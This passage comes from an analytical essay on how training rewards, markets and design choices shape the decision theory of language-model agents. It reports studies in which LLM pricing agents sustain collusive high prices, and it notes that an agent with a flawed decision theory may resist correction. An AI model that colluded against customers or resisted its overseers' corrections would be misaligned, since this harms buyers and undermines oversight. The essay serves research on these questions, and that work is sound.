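| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
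| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Patient agents of two different sizes | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues say their experiments don't identify how the agents come to collude, but two results suggest that the agents weren't reasoning about copies. First, the two short-sighted agents priced competitively. An agent that followed EDT or FDT and knew its rival was an exact copy would have chosen the high price even if it cared only about the current round. Second, the price increase almost disappeared with five sellers, although the argument for cooperating with exact copies applies to any number of them. Both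 results are what we would expect from agents that raised prices only because they feared retaliation. They are weak evidence against EDT and FDT, however, because agents following those theories would have behaved the same way if they didn't know they faced copies.

The largest differences came from patience, access to data, the number of sellers and the kind of program. Replacing one agent with a smaller model made almost no difference to the final price, so high prices don't require identical agents. The mixed pair did take longer to reach that price, and the larger model tended to set the high price while the smaller one followed.

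### Identical programs and different prices

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first ran conventional learning programs against one another, some for ten million rounds. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB. UCB scores each price by its record so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that price, and picks the price with the highest score. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the cost of the goods and 1 is the highest price allowed.

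Correlation between the copies may explain this. UCB doesn't choose at random, except perhaps to break ties, so two copies with similar histories will often set the same price at the same time. They then share the customers, and each learns that high prices are profitable, as if its own price had raised its rival's. Similarly, a learner facing a predictor that foresees its choices learns that one-boxing earns more. If this is right, UCB acts towards its copy as EDT recommends without representing the copy at all. Five of the seven pairings that included UCB ended near the competitive price. The exceptions were UCB against its copy and UCB against the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, where prices were much lower, at 0.25.

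Identical language-model agents reached very different prices depending on how the designers set them up. In one setup, each agent saw the raw record of both sellers' prices and chose a single price every round, and two such agents kept prices high. In another, each agent received a summary of past results every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price, and the program drew prices from those probabilities until the next summary. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues think the raw record makes it easy for agents to establish and maintain a high price, while a summary turns the problem into a search in which each failed attempt at a high price shifts probability towards lower ones.

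Both arrangements matched an agent with its copy, so being copies was not enough to make the agents cooperate. To predict how two instances of a model would treat each other, we would need to know how their owners had deployed them. Bichler and colleagues similarly conclude that regulators would need to examine the deployment as well as the model and the prompt.

### Markets with shared and mixed models

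Agents in real markets will often run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out that this is already common, in part because users choose from the few most capable models. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes and strategic choices, so even agents running on different models may be partly alike.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared markets in which every seller used the same model with mixed markets. The four models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Only the market in which each seller used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. If sharing a model were the main reason for high prices, partial mixing should also have reduced them.

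The mixed markets also show which models customers would select. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The more strongly a model tended to raise prices, the less it earned. Similarly, in one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, an agent that saw the raw price record set a high price, and its rival learned to undercut it.

A seller who compared profits in such a market would replace GPT with DeepSeek. If every seller did this, the models that keep prices up would disappear, and profits would probably fall for everyone, as they do when defectors replace cooperators. This is the clearest evidence of the pressure customers create, but it concerns which model earns more. A model could raise its prices for reasons unrelated to its decision theory.

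Prices can depart from competitive levels for reasons other than cooperation. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that prices and trades converged on the competitive outcome less well than in human markets. Its explanation is that models may be somewhat misaligned with the auction rules, and it treats collusion as only one of several obstacles to efficient trade.

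Researchers have also built markets in which agents act on both sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment where customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and buy from them. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a resale market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, the team copies the market and runs it for another seven days, with the model being tested controlling 20 agents and a base model controlling the other 80. Some versions instruct the 20 agents to exploit other traders. Another language model reads the agents' messages and reasoning to identify failures.

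With some changes, this design could separate the two kinds of selection. Researchers could measure how much one agent gains by exploiting others while the other 19 behave as usual, which is what a customer sees, and how much all 20 gain when they all exploit each other, which is what a provider sees. To isolate a decision theory, the test would also need one-off deals that don't affect later ones, and the agents would need to know whether they were facing a copy. CDT recommends the same choice whether or not the other agent is a copy, while EDT and FDT don't. The experiments that gave models similarity scores come closer to such a test than any of these market studies, but they used made-up games.

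### When cooperation is collusion

If two sellers' agents cooperate, their customers pay higher prices, so competition authorities may treat the cooperation as collusion. It's unclear how the law applies when nobody told the agents to cooperate and they communicate only through prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

Officials have nevertheless signalled that companies can't blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department has also brought a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets information sharing that lets firms coordinate, and they think their result on unequal access to data supports its reasoning.

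This pressure applies mainly to cooperation between competitors. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that keep their promises to each other are not fixing prices, and neither are two copies that divide up a task for one employer. A provider might therefore want a model that cooperates with its copies in most settings but competes with them when both are selling the same product. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to prompts telling them to avoid collusion, so providers could probably teach the distinction. A provider that serves both buyers and sellers also has a commercial reason to teach it, since high prices cost the buyers more than the sellers gain.

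Legal risk could also make agents harder to predict. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice that companies should not disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could see disclosure as communication with competitors. But agents need some of this information to recognise copies or to verify that another agent will keep its word. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policies promoting diverse algorithms could reduce collusion. Under such policies, copies would also meet less often.

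*Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that the firm that raises the price is often not the one that profits. Liability for conduct would fall on the firm whose agent raised the price, while the firm whose agent undercut it might keep the gains. The agents most willing to cooperate already earned the least in mixed markets, and such liability would give their owners another reason to replace them.

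## When do the pressures cancel or leave the decision theory open?

A single model can go through several of the processes described so far. Its developer may train it with own-action credit, select it by a score that includes its copies' results, and then release it to customers who compare individual earnings. These pressures can work against one another, and much of the training may not involve copies or predictors. The resulting system may fit no decision theory, or fit several equally well.

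### Tasks on which the theories agree

Most training tasks don't distinguish between the theories. If a model writes a program and earns a reward of 1 when the program passes its tests, the reward depends only on what the model wrote. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives the example of a vacuum robot on a grid that can move in four directions or suck up dirt. The robot's acts correlate only with their own effects, so EDT does as well there as a theory that represents causes.

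A model trained only on such tasks should mostly keep the views it absorbed from human writing. Those views could still shift, because the model uses the same weights for every task and habits can spread between tasks, as Kimi's did from games to questions about predictors. For example, a model that solves thousands of strategy problems against ordinary opponents may learn to look for the option that is better whatever the other player does. That option is right according to all three theories in those problems, but the same habit leads the model to defect against a copy of itself.

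A few Newcomb-like tasks could also decide the result. Suppose one task in 10,000 is a twin prisoner's dilemma with own-action credit, and the rest favour neither choice. The average pressure still favours defection, but it is 10,000 times weaker than if every task were such a dilemma. Kimi's training used about 36,000 graded answers. If the effect simply adds up, a developer would need about 360 million answers from the mixed training to produce the same shift.

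### Where opposite pressures balance

Suppose a model meets Newcomb's problem many times. In a share f of the episodes the training program gives shared credit, which favours one-boxing with a slope of +999,000. In the rest it gives own-action credit, with a slope of −1,000. If the model can't tell the two kinds of episode apart, the average slope is

f × 999,000 − (1 − f) × 1,000 = 1,000,000 × f − 1,000,

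which is zero when f is 0.1%. One episode with shared credit therefore offsets 999 with own-action credit. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the slopes are +1 and −1, so the average is 2f − 1 and the pressures cancel at one half.

The two balances differ because their payoffs differ. If an act lowers the agent's payoff by c and the matching response from a copy or predictor is worth b, the pressures cancel when f × b = c, where f is the share of episodes with shared credit. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with f in place of relatedness.

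The calculation assumes that training preserves the size of the payoffs, but many training programs don't. Standard GRPO sets each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when only two rewards are possible, the weights depend only on how many answers got each reward. If 8 of 16 answers got the higher reward, the weights are +1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by $1,000 or by $999,000.

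Suppose that in some groups all 16 answers face the same box, and in others a perfect predictor foresees each answer. Two-boxing gains $1,000 in the first kind of group and loses $999,000 in the second, but once rewards are divided by each group's standard deviation, the two kinds push equally hard in opposite directions. The share of groups with a predictor at which the pressures cancel therefore rises from 0.1% to one half. Kimi's training program subtracted the average but did not divide, so the size of the payoffs still mattered.

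Opposite pressures can also produce a stable compromise. Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability p in the version of the twin dilemma where a lone defector gets +10. The slope with respect to p is 9 − 16p under shared credit and −(1 + 8p) under own-action credit. If half the episodes are of each kind, the average slope is 4 − 12p, so training raises p when it is below 1/3 and lowers it when it is above. The model ends up cooperating a third of the time, whereas CDT recommends never cooperating and the best shared policy cooperates 9/16 of the time.

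### Chance near the balance

At exactly 0.1%, the pressures cancel only on average, because a batch of 1,000 Newcomb episodes often contains no episodes with shared credit, or several, rather than one. The table uses each episode's expected slope.

| Shared-credit episodes in the batch | Probability | Total slope for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −1,000,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | +1,000,000 |
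| 3 or more | 8% | +2,000,000 or more |

When steady pressures cancel, random pushes from individual training batches still move the model's probability of one-boxing up and down. Over n batches, these random pushes typically add up to about √n times the size of one push, while a steady pressure adds up to n times its size per batch. After 10,000 batches, a steady pressure only 1% as large as a typical random push has had about as much effect as the random pushes combined. Chance therefore matters most in short runs or when the pressures almost exactly cancel.

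Chance can also leave a model with a firm habit, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all agree. Once a model one-boxes only 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 answers include a one-boxing answer, so the model changes slowly and may stay near that rate for a long time. Two training runs on the same tasks could end with opposite habits, and each model might seem to have a settled view.

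Details of the training algorithm can change how much chance matters. Under standard GRPO, if only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, it gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each rewarded answer when half the group is rewarded. One lucky success by an unusual answer can therefore have a large effect.

Many training programs limit the ratio by which one update can raise an answer's probability, which could also favour the habits a model already has. If the limit is 20%, an answer with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses this as a possible reason why some models improved even when their rewards were random. If so, pressures that cancel would strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. But experiments with random rewards have given conflicting results, and the paper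 questions whether the limit has any useful effect on learning.

### Problems that penalise one theory

In some problems, followers of one decision theory lose far more than followers of others. The termite letter is an example of XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version in which the victim is an AI system that trades shares. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict what the system will do finds out whether the scandal is real, and demands $100 million only if either there is a scandal or the system will pay, but not both.

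A system that follows EDT pays, as it would for the termite letter. It therefore gets the demand 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, including the cost of real scandals. A system that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that also penalises EDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays more and a losing bet on them loses less, so an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox every time and loses $7 on average over the ten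 games. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

CDT also does badly in cases besides Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death predicts his choice perfectly, so he will die in either one. For $1, he can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of survival. Under CDT he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he already values one of the cities as if it offered at least a 50% chance. He therefore refuses the coin, although he knows that he will die without it.

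The table compares average results. It includes two prizes that Yudkowsky and Soares use to show that no decision theory does best everywhere. The FDT result for the baseball bets is based on the assumption that an FDT agent also bets on the Yankees, since its decision procedure does not affect the games.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accurate predictor | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
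| Blackmail of the share-trading system | −$0.6 million | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million |
| Ten baseball bets | $7 | −$7 | $7 |
| Prize for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Prize for anyone who follows EDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor rewards one-boxing whatever the agent's reasons, while the two prizes are unfair. They say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they concede that fairness is hard to define. For example, if a game punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would, the outcome depends only on behavior, yet an FDT agent always loses.

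Training and markets need not be fair, even if fairness is a good standard for judging theories. A developer who penalised any mention of copies in a model's written reasoning would penalise EDT and FDT directly, even if the model acted just as it would under CDT. A developer who trained a model to give FDT answers on a questionnaire would reward FDT directly.

### Can anyone know the mix of problems?

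Which theory earns most would depend on how often a system meets each problem and how much is at stake in it. By the table's figures, an EDT agent earns $979,000 more than a CDT agent each time they face Newcomb's problem. The termite letter costs the EDT agent about $900 a round, so it would take more than 1,000 such rounds to offset the gain from one Newcomb's problem. One round of the share-trading blackmail would offset the gain from about 100 Newcomb's problems.

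Developers could in principle measure the mix of decision problems during training. They would need to record which other agents shared the model's weights and how the training program assigned credit, because the same prompt can describe a game against a copy or against a stranger. The mix after release would be harder to predict, because other people choose which problems to create. An XOR blackmailer earns $99.6 million on average from a system that pays and nothing from one that refuses. If many systems followed EDT, which recommends paying, more people would have a reason to try this blackmail. Similarly, sellers who ship goods before payment would look for buyers' agents that keep their promises.

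XOR blackmail requires a blackmailer who has a reputation for honesty, predicts reliably and privately knows something the victim wants to know. Such cases are probably rare, so for now they exert only weak pressure against EDT. A forecast for later markets would have to predict both the AI systems and the people trying to exploit them, because each would depend on the other.

### Different reasons for the same acts

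Even strong, consistent pressure may not determine a decision theory. Suppose training teaches a model always to cooperate with its copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma. At least four explanations would fit its behaviour, and they lead to different acts elsewhere:

| What the model learned | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | A stranger that it knows someone has falsely labelled a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
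| EDT | One box | Pays | Defects |
| FDT | One box | Refuses | Defects |
| CDT, with equal concern for its copies' payoffs | Two boxes | Refuses | Defects |
| A rule to cooperate with anything labelled a copy | Unknown | Unknown | Cooperates |

Only new kinds of problem could distinguish these explanations, because all four recommend the same act in every round of this game. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions from its behaviour, assuming that behaviour fits some causal model of the world. These theoretical limits apply whatever method the observer uses.

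One example is the informal survey in which seven language models took one box and those that answered chose to smoke. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that the models also gave the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she does not remember any earlier waking. Thirders say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3. Besides the influence of online writing, the post suggests another possible explanation, that this combination is easier to reach by reasoning in words.

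This combination fits FDT and EDT with the tickle defence. It also fits CDT if the agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation, as a thirder would on learning that the predictor runs one. A predictor that used only statistics about similar models would help separate these explanations. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes, while EDT would recommend taking one if the model's choice were still evidence about the forecast.

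Knowing a system's decision theory is not enough to predict its acts either. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it intends. If that happens, it must pay $1,000 for a medical check. An EDT agent that expects to take $1 regards taking $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, so it takes $1, while one that expects to take $100 takes $100. Two systems could therefore follow the same theory and act differently because training gave them different expectations about themselves.

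### Separate habits for separate settings

The balance calculations assumed that the model could not tell its episodes apart. If it can, the pressures need not cancel. Suppose half of a model's training tasks are market games that reward each agent for its own profit, and half are team tasks that give every copy the same reward. The prompts look different, so the model can learn to defect in markets and cooperate in teams. Its average rate of cooperation would be 50%, but its rate on any one task would rarely be close to that.

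Kimi showed some of this separation after training. It usually called cooperation with a twin irrational, but not when the question mentioned LessWrong. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used only one kind of training game, so a model trained in many settings could have more such exceptions.

A model with separate habits would be hardest to predict in situations that resemble more than one training setting. For example, two copies of the model might negotiate a budget for two departments of the same company. The negotiation resembles a market, but the copies work for the same employer. A developer who had tested the model in both training settings would still not know which habit it would follow.

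### Would a CDT agent change itself?

An intelligent system might examine its own decision theory and replace it. If all such systems switched to the same theory, it would matter less which theory they got from training. Soares and Fallenstein argue against relying on this, because an agent has to use its present theory to judge the alternatives.

Suppose a CDT agent knows that somebody will copy it tomorrow and that it will then play the twin prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it changes itself today so that it will cooperate, the copy will inherit the change, and both will earn 1 instead of 0. CDT recommends the change because it causes both to cooperate. After the copying, a change to one agent no longer affects the other, so CDT recommends that neither change itself and both defect.

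The same reasoning applies to predictors. If a CDT agent expects on Monday that others will predict its choices, it has a reason to adopt a rule of one-boxing when the predictor examines it on Tuesday or later. It has no reason to one-box if the predictor examined it on Sunday, because nothing it does on Monday can affect that forecast. In Meacham's extreme case, the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if it can commit to any plan.

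For an AI system, this gap could be large. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has a copy of a system's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the code shows that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can change itself so that it will refuse. A CDT agent declines to change, because the researcher's forecast depends on the old code, and if the virus comes, refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Depending on its beliefs, the system might pay up to $49 million to avoid the change.

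One objection is that the CDT agent may be unsure whether it is the real system or the researcher's simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, cares about the real system's money, and assumes that the other instance will not change. If it is the simulation, changing saves the real system $100 million. If it is the real system, changing costs $50 million. Changing is worth $25 million on average, so CDT recommends it. The objection fails if the researcher can work out the system's behaviour without running it, or if the system can tell that it is not the simulation.

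Another objection is that a system that cares only about the reward in its current episode has no reason to change itself, because the change would help only in later problems. Crediting a system for its own actions within short episodes could produce both CDT-like acts and such short-term goals, and reflection would then change neither. There is also a philosophical reply. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind its later self and still be right to choose differently when the time comes.

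### Would an EDT agent bind itself?

Under EDT, an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes does best to commit to one-boxing before it looks. The commitment is strong evidence that the predictor filled the box, even if the predictor made its forecast long ago. The agent would also commit, before the announcements, to betting on the Yankees and, before any demand arrives, to refusing XOR blackmail. Meacham shows that committing in advance removes the loss in the Yankees case.

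The table shows what each agent does in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if it changes or binds itself at the stage in the left column.

| Stage | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor has not yet made its forecast | One box | One box | One box |
| The predictor has made it, but the agent has not seen the boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The agent can see that the box is full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

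An EDT agent can therefore still respond to old forecasts as long as it hasn't learned what they were. But a language model may already have learned them from its training text. Meacham considers an agent that knows the contents of the boxes from the beginning. It never expects one-boxing to make it rich, so it has no reason to commit to one-boxing.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use binding to defend standard decision theory. They think that if a theory leads to bad results only for agents that can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability, not in the theory. Meacham rejects this defence. He also distinguishes binding as an extra option that fixes what the agent will do later, like an unbreakable contract, from binding as the willpower to carry out a plan. An agent that always follows EDT can't use willpower to leave the $1,000 behind, because once it sees the full box, EDT recommends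 taking both boxes.

Language models usually lack the first kind of binding. A model can write a promise in its notes, but the next instance may not read them, and a developer can change the weights or instructions. A system that wrote its own training data or helped to design its successor would be better able to bind later versions.

Binding can also go wrong if the agent misjudges the problems it will meet. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000, but makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $1,000,000 times her error rate on average, so it is better than paying only when that rate is below 0.1%. An EDT agent that estimated the rate at 0.05% would bind itself to refuse. If the true rate were 0.5%, the agent would lose an average of $5,000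 per blackmailer, instead of the $1,000 it would lose by paying, and could not change its mind.

As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT is stable under reflection, but only in fair problems. An FDT agent that expected to be offered a prize for following EDT would have a reason to switch to EDT.

A model with separate habits is also harder to predict, because the outcome of its reflection depends on which habit guides it. If the model reflects by writing out arguments, the theory it endorses in discussion could replace the habits it learned in markets. In that case, Kimi would have been more likely to make itself more cooperative before its extra training than after it.

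## Can designers rely on selection instead of specifying a decision theory?

Training pressures can cancel each other out, and a system that examines its own decision theory may keep the faults it started with. A developer might therefore prefer to choose a decision theory and build it in. Soares and Fallenstein argue that developers of very capable systems need to understand how those systems decide, because tests can't cover situations that nobody has imagined. The main objection is that nobody yet knows which theory to choose.

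### The case for specifying

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate what selection can produce with an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have evolved such a circuit on a simulated board, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on the computer's motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. This design met the goal, but it would presumably have failed with no other computers nearby. Similarly, a model that cooperates with its copies in every training game could be relying on some feature of those games that is absent elsewhere.

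Soares and Fallenstein want an ideal procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it and identifies the agent's best act. Nobody could run this procedure, but developers could use it to judge whether a practical shortcut comes close to the right answer. Soares and Fallenstein think that people who can't define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to build systems that look for it in practice.

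They also argue that giving a system the right preferences is not enough. What a system aims at depends on its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call this combination its optimization target. A CDT agent that will face its copy changes itself to cooperate if it gets the chance before the copying, but not afterwards. Its preferences are the same at both times, so they can't explain the difference.

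### Why a causal decision theorist might not build a CDT agent

Suppose a designer writes one program that two copies will run in the twin prisoner's dilemma. CDT recommends writing "cooperate", for the same reason that it recommends that an agent change itself before somebody copies it. If the copies already exist and the designer can edit only one, CDT recommends making that copy defect, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2 if the other cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein similarly point out that a CDT agent pays a blackmailer once the threat has arrived, but CDT recommends that a designer build an agent that refuses.

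Some people who favour CDT therefore oppose building AI systems that always act on it. They use CDT to judge single acts, and building a system is itself an act whose effects include how others respond to the system. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that the same reasoning applies to EDT. Neither theory recommends building a system that always follows it, so someone convinced of either has a reason to build one that acts slightly differently.

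### The case against specifying

Agreeing not to build CDT agents leaves open what to build instead. Decision theorists still disagree after more than fifty years, so a developer who specifies a theory now has to take a side.

The theories also lack complete definitions. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two partial attempts to close the gap in the foundations of theories like FDT and find neither fully satisfactory. EDT can't assign an expected value to an act with probability zero, such as accepting an offer the agent is certain to refuse. CDT needs a causal diagram in which the agent's act is a single point, which is hard to draw for an agent that runs on several machines.

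Specifying a theory could also make a mistake permanent, since an agent that follows a bad theory may resist correction. A CDT agent, for example, might give up resources to avoid a change that would protect it from blackmail. A bad theory that emerges from training carries the same risk, but a developer who specifies the theory at least knows which errors to look for. On the other hand, a system that consistently follows one theory makes that theory's mistakes every time, while a model with mixed habits makes them only sometimes.

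### An overseer who scores each act

Some designs make the decision theory easier to revise. Oesterheld analyses approval-directed agents, an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Such an agent doesn't aim for any particular state of the world. It chooses the act that it expects will get the highest score from an overseer, which could be a person or a program. Oesterheld intends this as a model of reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the overseer. The process has four steps:

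1. The agent acts.
2. The overseer sees the act, and perhaps also some of what followed.
3. The overseer estimates how valuable the result is to the designer and gives the agent this expected value as a reward.
4. The agent, which anticipates all this in step 1, picks the act with the highest expected reward.

The overseer and the agent each calculate an expected value, using either EDT or CDT. The overseer can use P(o | a) or P(o | do(a)) to estimate what the act achieved, and the agent can use either kind of probability to predict its reward. The system therefore contains two decision theories, which may conflict.

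An overseer who accepts CDT faces a dilemma when it rewards an agent in Newcomb's problem. Once the agent has taken both boxes, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that it probably has only $1,000. So if the overseer always rewards the agent by this estimate, the agent can learn that one-boxing gets a better score. The overseer must either give scores it knows are inaccurate or encourage a choice it considers irrational. Oesterheld thinks it might prefer the inaccurate scores, because the reward is meant to make the agent choose well.

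He compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. In the other, someone secretly invests the money in the agent's goals, so the overseer can base the reward only on the agent's choice. The table shows the expected reward for taking one box and for taking both, assuming that the chance of a full box is 50% before anyone knows the choice.

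| | Overseer sees the money | Money hidden, overseer uses EDT | Money hidden, overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses CDT | $500,000 or $501,000: takes both | $900,000 or $101,000: takes one | $500,000 or $501,000: takes both |
| Agent uses EDT | $900,000 or $101,000: takes one | $900,000 or $101,000: takes one | $500,000 or $501,000: takes both |

If the overseer sees the money, it learns nothing more about the result from the agent's choice, so CDT and EDT overseers give the same reward. The agent's own theory then determines which choice it expects to earn a higher reward. If the overseer doesn't see the money, the reward depends only on the choice. Because the choice causes the reward, CDT and EDT agents predict the same reward for each choice, and the overseer's theory determines what the agent does.

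Oesterheld proves that this holds beyond Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision theory determines the choice if the act gives the overseer no information beyond what it has already observed, whether the overseer uses ordinary or causal probabilities. The overseer's decision theory determines the choice if its observations give it no information beyond the act.

Many real cases would fall in between. Suppose the overseer uses EDT and sees the money in a share s of episodes, and a CDT agent can't tell in advance which these are. One-boxing then raises its expected reward by

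(1 − s) × 799,000 − s × 1,000,

which is positive unless s is above 99.875%. The CDT agent therefore one-boxes unless the overseer misses the money in fewer than one episode in 800. If the overseer uses CDT and the agent EDT, the agent one-boxes as long as the overseer sees the money in more than one episode in 800. In both cases, the large stakes make the evidential calculation dominate.

A developer who wants to leave the decision theory to the overseer should therefore have the overseer score acts before it learns what followed. Christiano considers this essential to the idea. These scores are less accurate, which may slow learning. An overseer that uses both the act and the outcome needs to share the agent's decision theory, or the result will depend on the mixture.

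Oesterheld's analysis covers single decisions, although a decision can be the choice of a policy. His diagrams leave out the link between two copies that run the same program, but he expects the results to still hold with that link included. He also takes the agent's decision theory and world model as given, though in practice both depend on the learning algorithm.

### The learning algorithm

Developers also influence a system's decision theory by choosing how it learns. A value-based learner that compares individual actions will typically two-box against a predictor that knows its policy. The infra-Bayesian learner built by Aryal and colleagues compares whole policies instead, and also handles uncertainty differently from most learners.

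An ordinary Bayesian learner gives each possible environment a probability and averages over them. The infra-Bayesian learner can do this too, but when it has no basis for probabilities, it considers several environments and prepares for the worst of them. It keeps a set of formulas, each of which values a policy as

λ × (expected reward under one set of probabilities) + b,

where λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. A policy's value is the lowest figure that any formula gives, and the learner picks the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.

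A Bayesian learner discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian learner adds their value to b, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, as an updateless agent's choices do.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The learner one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward is

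10 × [(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

Expected earnings rise by 20α − 11 for each unit of p, the probability of one-boxing, so one-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 90%, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The team simulated a range of accuracies, with 1,000 episodes for each result, and the learner consistently chose the best policy. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

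The experiment tested planning rather than learning, because the designers gave the learner the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the forecast depends on its policy. The learner faced only one known environment, so preparing for the worst case was the same as maximising expected reward. Any program that used this information to compare policies would have one-boxed. Aryal and colleagues say that their learner one-boxes for the right reason, while an EDT agent does so because it misunderstands what causes what. But the designers supplied the learner's understanding when they described the problem, so the result is closer to specifying a decision theory than to letting one emerge.

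The team also tested the learner in a game that it did have to learn. One option gave 1 point 70% of the time, and the other gave 1 point 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% option sometimes lost the learner 1,000 points. The table shows each learner's median loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew which world they were in.

| | Infra-Bayesian learner | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
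| 99% of worlds risky, Bayesian learner expects this | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% of worlds risky, Bayesian learner expects 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds risky, Bayesian learner expects this | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Preparing for the worst protected the learner when its starting belief was badly wrong, but made it lose more when the world was usually safe. A developer who chose this method for its behaviour in Newcomb's problem would also get this caution. The implementation handles only small problems whose state doesn't change, and Aryal and colleagues leave open how to extend it to large neural networks.

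### Choices that developers already make

A developer can influence a system's decision theory without having any view on the subject. Consider a company that is training a model to negotiate. Its engineers have practical reasons for each of these choices:

| Engineering choice | Practical reason | Likely effect on how the model treats its copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward each instance for its own profit | Clear feedback on each decision | Defection |
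| Reward every instance for the total profit | The company cares about the total | Cooperation, also with strangers whose profit counts |
| Reward own profit against an older, frozen version | The opponent stays the same during training | Defection, because updates can't change the opponent |
| Score a plan before the deal is complete | Quicker and cheaper | Follows the scorer's decision theory |

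Rewarding each instance with the total also slows learning. If 100 instances act independently, random variation in the other 99 instances' rewards makes the variance of the total about 100 times that of one instance's own reward. The training program then needs roughly 100 times as many episodes to learn as much about one instance's decision. An engineer who switched to individual rewards to save computation would also make the model more likely to defect against its copies.

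A developer who has no opinion about Newcomb's problem still has to choose which rewards to count and whom the model plays against. Relying on selection means accepting the effects of those choices on the model's decision theory.

### What a developer can do

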